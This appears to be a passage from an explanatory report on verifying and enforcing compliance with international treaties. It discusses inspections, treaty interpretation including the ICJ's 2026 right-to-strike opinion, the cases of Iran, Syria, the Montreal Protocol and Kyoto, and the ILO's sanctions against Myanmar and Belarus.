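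IAEA staff collect data and draw a conclusion about each state, such as that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The test-ban organisation's staff collect and analyse data, then pass the results to member states, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. Leaving that decision to states makes it easier for the staff to keep working when governments disagree about a case, but a government with poor scientific resources may have to rely on the judgement of a better equipped one.

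Seismic data can show that there was an explosion, but not that it was nuclear. To prove that, investigators need radioactive traces or a visit to the site. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but they can't begin until it enters into force. Until then, the organisation can only gather evidence that doesn't require access to the site.

### Challenge inspections

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to request a challenge inspection, which looks stronger than the IAEA's special inspection. It can go to any site, declared or undeclared, and the suspected state cannot veto it.

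No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Even in Syria, the OPCW investigated with specially created teams instead. The reasons are partly guesswork. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal how it got its information, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return.

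It is therefore hard to say what the right to challenge has achieved. Perhaps states have kept the Convention because they knew anyone could challenge them. It is equally possible that cheats learned to ignore a threat nobody carried out. Random inspections avoid this problem because no government has to accuse another first.

### What a refusal proves

A state that turns inspectors away almost certainly has something to hide, but what it is hiding may not be a violation. Most governments keep outsiders out of military bases even when nothing illegal is going on there.

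How strongly a refusal suggests cheating depends on how often innocent states refuse too. In an invented example, inspectors make 1,000 requests for access, 100 of them to states that are cheating. If the cheats refuse 90 requests and the innocent states refuse 180, only a third of the refusals come from cheats. Inspectors could instead offer managed access, which lets a state cover up secret equipment unrelated to the treaty. If the innocent states then refuse only 18 requests and the cheats still refuse 90, 83 percent of the refusals come from cheats. Protecting a state's secrets can therefore also help the inspectors, because it removes innocent reasons for refusing.

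At a meeting on 8 April 1993, a week after the Board's finding, the IAEA said that it was prepared to consider arrangements to protect any military aspects of the two North Korean sites, according to an IAEA report. North Korea still did not let the inspectors in. After that, its argument that the sites were military was a much weaker explanation for keeping them out.

Even strong suspicion is not proof, and a state can keep making excuses. Dorn and Scott note that North Korea always claimed to be in full compliance, even while it was refusing access. Treaties deal with this by making access a separate obligation, so a state that refuses access it has promised breaks that obligation regardless of what inspectors would have found.

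Safeguards agreements allow the IAEA's Board to find non-compliance if, given all the relevant facts, the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, explains that this is because definitive proof of diversion is likely to be hard to get. The Board can also call on a state to take a step it considers "essential and urgent" for verification, as it did with Iran in November 2022, according to the IAEA (2023).

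Under these rules, a state that refuses faces consequences whatever its motive. But showing that it broke a procedural rule doesn't supply the missing facts. A state may refuse because it is hiding a weapon or because it is hiding an embarrassing but legal accident. Both refusals break the same rule, and other governments would need to react to them very differently.

### Three inspections or seven

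In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections, and the United States wanted seven.

The formula for random inspections gives a rough estimate of how much difference seven inspections would have made compared with three. If one of 50 ambiguous tremors in a year was a test, three random inspections would have had a 6 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 14 percent chance. If four were tests, the chances of finding at least one would have been 23 and 46 percent. Real inspectors would have done better by visiting the most suspicious events first.

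Neither government could calculate what chance was high enough. As the War on the Rocks article points out, neither number came from a technical expert, and each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. More inspections would have given the Americans more assurance and more opportunities to spy. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work, so a compromise of five inspections might not have saved the agreement. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not the underground tests that would have required inspections.

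The IAEA's significant quantities involve a similar choice. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. In the store of 100 containers with 4 kg each, a cheat would have to empty only one, and inspectors would have to measure 90 containers instead of 69 for the same 90 percent chance of detection. Moore describes the IAEA as chronically underfunded and says this makes any change to the figure politically charged among its member states.

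## Who decides what the treaty means and whether it was broken?

Expert committees regularly interpret what a treaty requires, but almost none of them can bind a state to their interpretation. Governments usually keep the power to declare a breach for themselves. Problems arise when a committee reads a treaty as containing an obligation that some members never thought they had accepted, or when governments delay declaring a breach because of which state committed it.

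### What a committee's reading is worth

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, a reader starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The reader must also take account of the parties' later conduct, called subsequent practice, if it "establishes the agreement of the parties" about the meaning. Article 32 adds weaker aids, such as the records of the negotiations, which can confirm a reading or help with an unclear text. Later conduct that falls short of showing agreement is also one of these weaker aids.

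Suppose every member of the imaginary treaty on refrigerant chemicals left recycled material out of its import figures for ten years and nobody objected. That would be good evidence that the members agree the limit doesn't cover recycled material. If a third of them had counted it, there would be no such agreement. If the treaty's expert committee had announced early on that recycled material doesn't count, the announcement would not itself be practice under Article 31, because the committee is not a party to the treaty. It would start to matter under that article when governments acted on it.

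In 2018 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, considered how the pronouncements of treaty committees whose members serve in a personal capacity affect interpretation. In its thirteenth conclusion on subsequent practice, it concluded that these pronouncements may give rise to practice among states, or refer to it, but that nobody should presume a silent state accepts a committee's reading. Without that rule, a foreign ministry would have to read every committee report and object to each paragraph it disliked. The Commission also left room for the committees to contribute to interpretation in other ways, but did not say how much their views should count.

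The International Court of Justice (ICJ) had already ruled on how much weight to give a supervisory body's interpretation of a treaty. In 1996 the Congolese authorities arrested and expelled Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman who had lived in the country for three decades. Guinea sued on his behalf, partly under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Human Rights Committee, the group of independent experts that supervises the Covenant, had previously interpreted its article on expulsion. In 2010 the Court held that it was "in no way obliged" to follow the Committee's interpretation, but that it should give it "great weight". The Court's reasons were clarity, consistency and legal security. Individuals and governments both need to know what the treaty requires, and they can't if each body reads it differently. The passage reappears in the Court's *Right to Strike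 under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026).

Eleven years later the Court disagreed with a supervisory committee. The United Arab Emirates had ordered Qataris to leave the country in 2017, and Qatar argued that this broke the convention against racial discrimination, which covers distinctions based on "national origin". The committee that supervises the convention had said that treating people differently because of their citizenship could count as discrimination under it. The Court considered the committee's view but decided in 2021 that "national origin" does not include a person's current nationality. This ended Qatar's case, because the Court had no jurisdiction over complaints outside the convention.

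In both judgments, the Court worked out its own reading of the treaty and compared it with the relevant committee's. The Committee's earlier decisions supported the Court's reading in Diallo's case, while the committee in Qatar's case disagreed with it. The "great weight" given to a committee's view did not lead the judges to depart from the text in either case.

### The right to strike

The ILO's Convention No. 87 of 1948 protects freedom of association. According to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*, 157 of the 187 ILO member states have ratified it. The Convention gives unions and employers' associations the right to organise their activities and formulate their programmes, but it does not contain the word "strike".

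The ILO's Committee of Experts, whose members the Governing Body appoints as individuals, filled the gap slowly. In 1959 it saw only "a possibility" that a ban on strikes might conflict with the Convention. In 1973 it called a general ban a considerable restriction on what unions could do for their members, and in 1983 it called such a ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association. By 1992 it was saying outright that the right to organise activities "includes recourse to strikes". Each step was small, and the member states did not vote between one step and the next.

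Other ILO bodies also came to read Convention No. 87 as protecting the right to strike. The Committee on Freedom of Association, which draws its members equally from governments, employers and workers, called strikes an essential part of trade union rights in 1952 but did not link them to the Convention until 1977. Five commissions of inquiry, set up to examine complaints against particular countries, read the Convention the same way.

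In 1989, employers' representatives began to argue that the Convention did not cover strikes and that the experts had no authority to interpret it. The ILO Constitution sends questions about the meaning of its conventions to the ICJ, so in their view the Governing Body could not have given that job to the experts without amending the Constitution. According to Third World Network, the workers' side answered that every supervisory body has to interpret the standards it supervises.

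The employers also had practical worries. Wolters Kluwer's *Right to Strike at the International Court of Justice* mentions political strikes and strikes in essential services, and describes the employers' complaint about the experts' influence on other courts. The European Court of Human Rights had relied heavily on ILO findings, especially in Turkish cases. The ILO experts' opinions are not binding, but employers had reason to care about them because the European Court's judgments bind the losing state.

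In 2012 the dispute stopped a committee of the ILO's annual conference from discussing any cases of non-compliance. Each year the committee picks some of the countries that the experts have criticised and discusses their cases in public. That year the employers refused to discuss any case that came under Convention No. 87 or mentioned a right to strike, and they and the workers couldn't agree on a list. A government accused of using forced labour therefore escaped discussion too. The committee later resumed its work but has avoided the right to strike in its conclusions ever since.

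In 2013, the employers asked for the experts' reports to carry a notice that their views were neither authoritative nor binding. Negotiations continued for another ten years. In 2015, the governments on the Governing Body declared that freedom of association could not be fully realised without a right to strike, but this did not settle the dispute with the employers.

In July 2023 the workers finally acted on the employers' point about the Court and asked for a referral. Their two questions, which the International Labour Organization (2023) passed on in its request file, were whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike, and whether the experts had the competence to decide that it does and to set out the limits of the right. The Governing Body dropped the second question before it voted in November to send the first to the ICJ.

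### The Court's answer

On 21 May 2026 the Court decided by ten votes to four that the Convention protects the right to strike. It began with the text, reasoning that a strike is something unions do to advance their members' interests and so fits the ordinary meaning of "activities". The Convention has clauses that limit its protections, for example for the police and armed forces, but none of them excludes strikes.

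The Court then looked for subsequent practice and did not find enough. A significant majority of the parties had accepted the experts' reading, but a number had opposed it, and the Court held that conflicting positions rule out an agreement under Article 31. The experts' statements did not in themselves count as practice, a distinction the International Law Commission had already made.

The Court also drew on two human rights covenants of 1966. One expressly protects the right to strike, and both refer to Convention No. 87. Only four parties to the Convention belong to neither covenant, and the Court found that all four seemed to accept the right anyway. One of them, Kiribati, had amended its strike legislation after the Committee of Experts asked it to. The request was not binding, but it helped produce the kind of state conduct that judges look for.

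The best evidence against the right to strike was in the negotiating record. In 1948 the ILO's own secretariat had endorsed the view of several governments that the planned convention concerned freedom of association and not strikes. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs relied on the drafting history in its statement to the Court, arguing that strikes fell outside the Convention whatever the supervisory bodies thought. The Court called the record inconclusive because the drafters had mostly discussed strikes by public officials. Judge Tomka, who dissented, accused the majority of picking the parts of the record that suited it. His complaint is hard to dismiss, since some governments had wanted to keep strikes in general out of the Convention, and the Convention has no clause on strikes.

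The Court weighed the experts' reading only after reaching its own conclusion, which that reading confirmed. It noted that the ILO's bodies differ from human rights committees but do a similar job, and held that it could give their pronouncements "great weight" as a supplementary means of interpretation. It repeated that it had no obligation to follow them.

How much authority this gives the experts is already disputed. The Court declined to consider their competence because the Governing Body had deliberately removed that question. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026), Tomka thought the Court had answered it anyway, since giving an interpretation great weight validates the body that made it. Judge Bhandari voted with the majority but would have given the experts' interpretations "due weight", decided case by case, because employers, workers and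 governments all have seats in the ILO's system and its bodies are less like courts. Judge Tladi questioned whether the Court needed to place such pronouncements under Article 32 at all.

Tomka's argument goes a little too far, because judges often rely on a respected textbook without implying that its author has any power over the parties. But unlike textbook authors, the ILO's experts summon governments to explain themselves, and they will surely cite the opinion the next time an employer tells them to limit themselves to the facts.

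The opinion also leaves much of the dispute unresolved. The Court did not address the content of the right, so it did not decide whether a government may ban strikes in hospitals or require two weeks' notice. The employers most resented the experts' rulings on these matters. Völkerrechtsblog expects the experts to keep developing the conditions, still without binding force, and the employers to keep contesting them.

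### Iran

Under nuclear safeguards, governments decide whether a state has broken its obligations. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and calls on the state to put it right. It must then report the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

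The case against Iran began when inspectors found traces of processed uranium at places that Iran had never declared. The agency spent years asking where the material had come from. In a report to the Board at the end of May 2025, the Director General, Rafael Grossi, linked several sites to undeclared nuclear work that had mostly ended by the early 2000s, and described Iran's explanations as not credible. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

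The Board based its finding of non-compliance on Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared material. Much of the undeclared work was more than twenty years old, and the traces did not show that Iran was building a bomb in 2025. Governments voting on the finding could accept all the inspectors' measurements and still disagree about whether Iran's conduct amounted to non-compliance.

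Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. An operation on that scale must have been prepared long before the Board voted, so the finding probably did not cause it. But Iran has used the timing as an argument ever since. In late June it suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran said it did so because the agency had failed to condemn the attacks and because of concerns about safety.

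UN sanctions returned three months later, through a process that did not depend on the Board's finding. In 2015 Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers, and the Security Council had lifted its sanctions. Under the resolution lifting them, any participant in the deal could complain of "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

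Britain, France and Germany made the complaint on 28 August 2025. They relied on the IAEA's figures, but the judgement that Iran's conduct was "significant non-performance" was their own, and no inspectorate, board or court had ruled on it. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes on 19 September, and the old sanctions returned automatically at the end of that month. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as legally invalid, arguing among other things that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves.

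| Date | Organ | What it voted on | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA Board | Finding Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 19 September 2025 | Security Council | Keeping UN sanctions lifted (failed) | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 20 November 2025 | IAEA Board | Telling Iran to report on its uranium and bombed sites "without delay" | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA Board | Reporting Iran to the Security Council and General Assembly | 23 | 3 | 8 |

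The November resolution also extended the agency's mandate to report on Iran's programme, according to Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هستهایش گزارش دهد»*. But the Board did not send the June finding to the UN Security Council. The Statute requires it to do so but sets no deadline, and the Board put this off three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It sent the finding in September 2026, almost fifteen months after making it, with Russia, China and Niger voting against.

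Few people expect much from the referral. It was the first of its kind for Iran in twenty years, but Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Iran denies non-compliance and says the American and Israeli attacks explain why it refuses access. This doesn't answer the June 2025 finding, which predates the war and concerns the uranium traces, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran has a better case on access to the bombed sites. The IAEA has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and a country under fire has a reason to keep visitors away from damaged buildings. But under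 the Vienna Convention, a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty, so Iran can't rely on its June 2025 law.

By mid-November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. American and Israeli strikes had started another war on 28 February, and Iran's nuclear facilities had been attacked again. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September but have never inspected a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), he suggested that the agency wanted to learn how well the American weapons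 had worked.

Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. At that level, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. The IAEA believes that over 200 kg of the enriched uranium is still at one site but cannot check. In its report of 13 November, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". Inspectors can make that statement without a vote, and other governments may learn more from it than from the Board's resolution.

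### Syria

During the Syrian civil war, governments argued over whether investigators should be allowed to name the side that had used chemical weapons, or only say that someone had.

The Syrian government itself asked the UN to investigate an alleged attack in March 2013. The Secretary-General appointed a team under Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist. The team reached Damascus in August, after months of argument over where it could go. Three days later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Ghouta. The team took blood and soil samples, interviewed survivors and reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had used it.

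The report did include the angles at which some of the rockets had struck. Outside analysts used these angles to trace the rockets' paths back from the craters, and found that the paths crossed at a Syrian army base. Others objected that some of the rockets could not have flown that far. Sellström's team had collected much of the evidence about who carried out the attack, but left amateurs and advocacy groups to argue about what it meant.

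After Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014, with Syria's agreement, to look into reports of chlorine attacks. This mission too could establish only whether someone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, not who had used them. It found that someone had done so repeatedly, and each report made it more noticeable that the attackers had not been identified.

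In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously, with Russia's support, to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW that could identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas. In October 2017 it reported that the government was also responsible for a sarin attack that had killed more than eighty people at Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia had vetoed an extension of the Mechanism's mandate two days before the report came out. It criticized the investigators' methods, including their failure to visit the site, and in November it vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate.

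Supporters of attribution then looked for an organ without a veto. The OPCW's Conference can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and in June 2018 Britain proposed that it give OPCW staff the power to attribute attacks. The proposal passed by 82 votes to 24. Russia argued that the Conference had exceeded its powers, because the Convention did not mention attribution and only the Security Council could authorise it. Supporters replied that the Conference has a duty to oversee the Convention and promote its purpose, and can hardly do so without knowing who is breaking it.

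Identifying who dropped a cylinder is as much fact-finding as identifying what was in it. States treated it as political because in Syria the answer came close to a verdict. The Convention bans its members from using chemical weapons under any circumstances, so once investigators say that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped the chlorine, there is almost nothing left to interpret. The new team still left the final decision to politicians. It reports whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone was responsible, and says that it is not a court and has no authority to make the final finding of non-compliance. The Conference made its own decision in April 2021, when it voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights.

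### Who should make the finding?

Experts have an obvious advantage over governments when the accused state has powerful allies. Russia and China sided with Iran by voting against the Board's resolutions of November 2025 and September 2026, and neither vote can have been based on new evidence about uranium particles. Western governments can be partial too. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance. A year later it found Iran non-compliant for hiding a much larger programme. The difference in scale and South Korea's cooperation may justify the different treatment, but its alliance with the United States probably also helped.

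Impartial experts can still be wrong or disagree with each other. After the OPCW reported in 2019 on a chlorine attack at Douma, two of its former inspectors disputed the conclusion, and Russia exploited their dissent. The OPCW's Director-General replied that the evidence did not support their claims. The attribution team later investigated and blamed the Syrian air force, but Russia did not accept that finding either.

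The argument for letting politicians decide is that somebody has to act on the finding, and governments can. The 87 governments that voted that Syria had broken the Convention committed themselves in public, and each has export controls and diplomats to use. An expert committee can only publish its findings. Governments also find it harder to disown a finding they made themselves. The drawback is delay and bargaining. The Board took fifteen months over Iran, even though its Statute requires it to report non-compliance.

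Critics also worry that expert bodies overreach. If a committee can read a right to strike into the word "activities" over thirty years, a state that agreed to the text ends up with a duty it never accepted and its parliament never debated. Governments that wanted such a duty could have negotiated an additional treaty. Critics can also argue that states will promise less, or refuse supervision, if they expect their promises to grow. The 2012 breakdown at the ILO shows that a backlash against one interpretation can damage the supervision of every other rule too.

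Defenders of the committees reply that nobody can apply a rule without interpreting it. An expert who reads a government's report on a law that bans strikes has to say something about it, and saying that the Convention doesn't cover strikes would also be an interpretation. The committee's view doesn't bind anyone. A state that disagrees can object, and under the International Law Commission's conclusion it doesn't lose its position by staying quiet. The ILO dispute could also have been taken to the Court at any time.

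This reply is convincing for a committee that works on its own. It is weaker once other institutions rely on the committee's interpretations, because a non-binding view can then appear in a binding judgment. A state that objected all along may lose the argument without ever having had a chance to prevail. The ICJ's opinion is somewhat reassuring, because the judges examined the text and the parties' conduct before they turned to the experts, and the objecting states did prevent the Court from finding an agreement under Article 31.

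The overreach objection is also weaker when a committee is applying a number than when it is interpreting a word. Drafters who fear that experts will interpret a treaty too creatively can therefore write specific terms, or name a court that must answer disputed questions within a fixed time. The ILO had a court but no deadline, and its members argued for 34 years after the employers first objected before the question was referred.

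Voting rules may matter as much as the choice between experts and politicians. The Joint Investigative Mechanism ended because it needed a new vote to continue and one state could block it. The sanctions on Iran returned because their opponents needed to win a vote to stop them. A treaty can treat findings the same way, letting an expert report stand unless a large majority of governments rejects it within, say, sixty days. Governments would give up some control, since a few unconvinced members could no longer stop a finding by abstaining.

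A more modest protection is to let the experts publish before the politicians meet, as the ILO already does. When its conference committee refused to discuss any cases in 2012, the experts had already published their comments on the countries concerned.

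## What can be corrected without coercion?

A state may break a treaty because its customs service can't count imports or because its lawyers misread the rule. Training can fix a weak customs service and a letter can clear up a misreading, without any power to punish. Deliberate cheating is harder to correct, and political scientists disagree about how many breaches are deliberate.

### From a letter to a countermeasure

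Dialogue is the mildest means of correction. If the ozone secretariat suspects a breach of the Montreal Protocol, it asks the country for information. The country normally has three months to reply before the secretariat reports the matter to all the members, according to UNEP, the UN Environment Programme. The ILO sometimes sends a representative of its Director-General to talk to a government in person. Romano describes these visits as very flexible, since the envoy can advise, mediate disputes and occasionally establish facts.

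Advice helps governments that don't know what a treaty requires of them. Members of the Montreal Protocol must report baseline data, the early figures against which later cuts are measured. The treaty's ten-member Implementation Committee repeatedly told countries without real figures that they could send estimates, and many then did. In *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, Victor (1996) thinks a few of them may not have known that estimates were allowed.

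A country that knows its duty may still lack the staff or equipment to carry it out, so treaty bodies also offer money and technical help. They may ask for an action plan with dates and check progress against it. If a body publishes the names of countries that have fallen behind, officials in those countries may act faster to avoid embarrassment.

Some treaties allow harsher measures. In 1992 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted a short list of possible responses to non-compliance, set out in UNEP's *Annex V*. The list runs from assistance to cautions to the suspension of rights under the treaty, including rights to trade, technology and funding. Marauhn calls such suspensions "in-treaty sanctions". A treaty organ can also refer the case to another body, and other states can take countermeasures.

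| Means | Example | Is it coercive? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Asking a government why its figures are missing | No |
| Advice | Explaining that estimates are acceptable | No |
| Money and technical help | Paying for a customs database | No, but withdrawing promised help is |
| Agreed action plan | Setting yearly targets for phasing out a chemical | No, if the state accepts the targets |
| Publicity | Naming the countries that have not reported | Not in itself, though others may react |
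| Loss of treaty privileges | Suspending the right to vote or trade | Yes |
| Referral | Sending a case to the Security Council | Only if the other organ imposes something |
| Countermeasures | Suspending another treaty benefit owed to the state | Yes |

On this ladder, coercion usually begins when the members suspend a state's privileges, because the state then loses something it was entitled to. Referral ranks above suspension because it can lead to much worse consequences. After the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. But the Council took no action after the Board referred North Korea in 2003.

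Money is the hardest case to classify. If a fund offers a country a new grant on condition that it reports its imports, the country can refuse and be no worse off than before. If the members stop a grant they have already promised, they impose a cost on the country, though its finance minister may not see much difference between losing a promised grant and missing out on a new one.

### Five countries report themselves

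The Montreal Protocol's committee could only discuss cases, publish reports and make recommendations. In 1993 it invited nine countries to come and explain why they had persistently failed to send their baseline data. Six came, and five countries either brought the data or sent it shortly before the meeting. Only two of the nine had to be invited again the following year.

These countries only needed to fill in a form, but reporting in general stayed poor. In 1995, about half of the members had not sent their annual figures for 1993. Victor found that grants for collecting data helped developing countries much more than the committee's questions did. Where grants also failed, the members could cut off the money. When they threatened to do this to Mauritania, it sent its data almost at once.

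The committee's first formal cases were much harder. Members not classed as developing countries had to stop consuming almost all CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1 January 1996. In 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine announced they might miss the deadline. Their economies were in transition from communism, and Russia was the only one of the five with a large CFC industry.

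They had planned to ask the meeting of all members for a five-year grace period. Instead, the request went to the Implementation Committee under a clause that lets a country report its own non-compliance after making its best efforts to comply. According to Marauhn, the Soviet Union had proposed this clause because it suited the conciliatory character of the procedure.

Russia and Bulgaria also sat on the committee and attended its session of 31 August 1995, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995). The rule barring a country from helping to draft the recommendations on its own case therefore had some practical use.

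The committee treated the request as five separate cases. It thought Poland and Bulgaria might still meet the deadline, and asked the other three for plans for returning to compliance. It judged all three plans inadequate and sent them back for more technical detail and a clearer political commitment. Countries could get more time and help, but the committee refused to adapt the treaty's limits to any one of them.

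In December 1995 the meeting of all members adopted most of what the committee recommended. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* notes that Russia was in compliance that year but was expected to be out of compliance in 1996. Russia had to report every year on its progress, its trade in the chemicals and its recycling plants. It could export the chemicals to certain other former Soviet republics, but had to make sure they didn't resell them. International aid would depend on Russia settling with the committee any questions about its reports and conduct.

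The trade rule was the part of the decision closest to coercion. The committee had proposed a wider limit on exports, which Belarus and Ukraine accepted. Russia wanted to keep selling to developing countries, which the treaty allowed in order to meet those countries' basic needs. The final wording did not clearly prohibit these sales.

Most of the committee's influence came from money provided by the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund outside the treaty that had no obligation under it to Belarus, Russia or Ukraine. The GEF would not approve new projects in those countries until the treaty's organs had broadly approved their plans. Russia had ignored repeated requests for baseline data, even for estimates, but supplied it in full when the committee made the data a condition of approving its plan. Victor concludes that "soft" methods worked better because they had a "hard" edge.

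### Late, but out of the business

Russia missed the deadline by several years. It had mostly stopped making and using CFCs by 2000, though it kept getting yearly exemptions for medical sprays and its aerospace industry, according to the GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2010). Donors paid its factories to close. UNEP head Klaus Toepfer said the closures would remove half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, as edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories* reported. The GEF spent $27.2 million on its main Russian project, which closed in June 2004 instead of December 2001, according to Ranja's *GEF EO Terminal Evaluation Review Form for OPS4* (2008).

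Ukraine received $23.2 million. The members refused its request to keep importing CFCs until 2010 to service its refrigerators. Ukraine then promised to finish the phase-out by 2002 and kept that promise for most of the chemicals. It continued to import CFCs for medical sprays until 2005, with the members' permission.

It is difficult to say how much of this was due to the procedure. The GEF's evaluators measured consumption in "ODP tonnes", which weight each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy. The 18 formerly communist countries that the GEF helped used about 304,000 ODP tonnes in 1986, 21,000 in 1996 and 1,665 in 2007. Consumption had therefore fallen by 93 percent by 1996, and much of that fall happened because the countries' economies had collapsed.

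The later fall is better evidence that the help worked, because the economies were growing again by then and consumption would normally have grown with them. But the GEF Evaluation Office had no control group of similar countries that received no help. Half of the 18 countries also joined the European Union, which had its own stricter rules. In Russia, businesses told the evaluators that CFCs were still easy to buy years after the phase-out.

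### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee had two branches, one to help countries comply and one to enforce the rules. If a developed country emitted more than its allowance in the first period, 2008 to 2012, the enforcement branch could deduct 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period for every tonne of excess. The branch could also demand an action plan and suspend the country's right to sell emission permits.

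In practice the branch dealt mainly with poor accounting. It suspended Greece from emissions trading in April 2008 because its system for estimating emissions was inadequate, and restored its rights that November after Greece fixed the system. Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine later went through much the same process. Coercion worked in these cases, but improving a statistical office costs far less than changing how a country produces its energy.

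Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17 percent above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the government announced that it would leave the treaty. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said that staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, largely for buying permits abroad. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the period for meeting the target.

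The penalty would have deducted tonnes from a country's emissions allowance for the next period, but Canada had already refused to accept a target for that period, so it had no allowance to deduct them from. The penalty's legal basis was also doubtful, because Article 18 of the Protocol required an amendment for any binding consequences, and the members had adopted the procedure by an ordinary decision.

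Canada's government had given up on the target years before it withdrew, and the United States, its main trading partner, had never joined, so enforcement alone does not explain Canada's exit. But the exit does show that a treaty's penalties can only be as strong as a state's wish to remain a member.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has a single committee of twelve experts, which must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. The committee can open a case if a country fails to submit a national climate target or certain required reports. It may then talk to the government, help it find funding or suggest an action plan. It can't judge whether a target is ambitious enough, and countries are not legally bound to achieve the targets they set.

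Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, whereas Kyoto's targets covered only developed countries. But a gentle procedure doesn't guarantee that countries will stay. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined the next year and left again in January 2026. The Paris committee can help get countries to submit their reports, but it has no authority over the size of their emissions cuts, so it can't be expected to achieve what Kyoto's enforcement branch couldn't.

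### The ILO's last resort

The ILO went more than eighty years without using its strongest power. Under Article 33 of its Constitution, if a state ignores the recommendations of a commission of inquiry, the Governing Body may propose whatever action it considers "wise and expedient" to secure compliance. The annual conference then votes on the proposal.

The first case was Myanmar, where a commission of inquiry found in 1998 that the authorities were using forced labour on a wide scale, for example to carry loads for the army. In June 2000 the conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their relations with Myanmar and make sure that they were not helping the practice to continue. The ILO could not impose an embargo itself, so the effect of this request depended on what its members did.

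Myanmar accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a procedure for victims' complaints in 2007. The ILO lifted its restrictions in 2012 and 2013, after the generals began to share power with civilians. Western sanctions probably contributed to these changes, but governments had imposed them for several reasons, including the imprisonment of opposition leaders. After the army seized full power again in 2021, a new commission reported grave violations, and in June 2025 the conference used Article 33 against Myanmar a second time.

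The other country was Belarus, where a commission of inquiry reported in 2004 that the government was interfering with independent trade unions. The European Union withdrew some of Belarus's tariff preferences in 2007 because of these findings. The conference did not invoke Article 33 until 2023, by which time the authorities had dissolved the independent unions and jailed many of their leaders.

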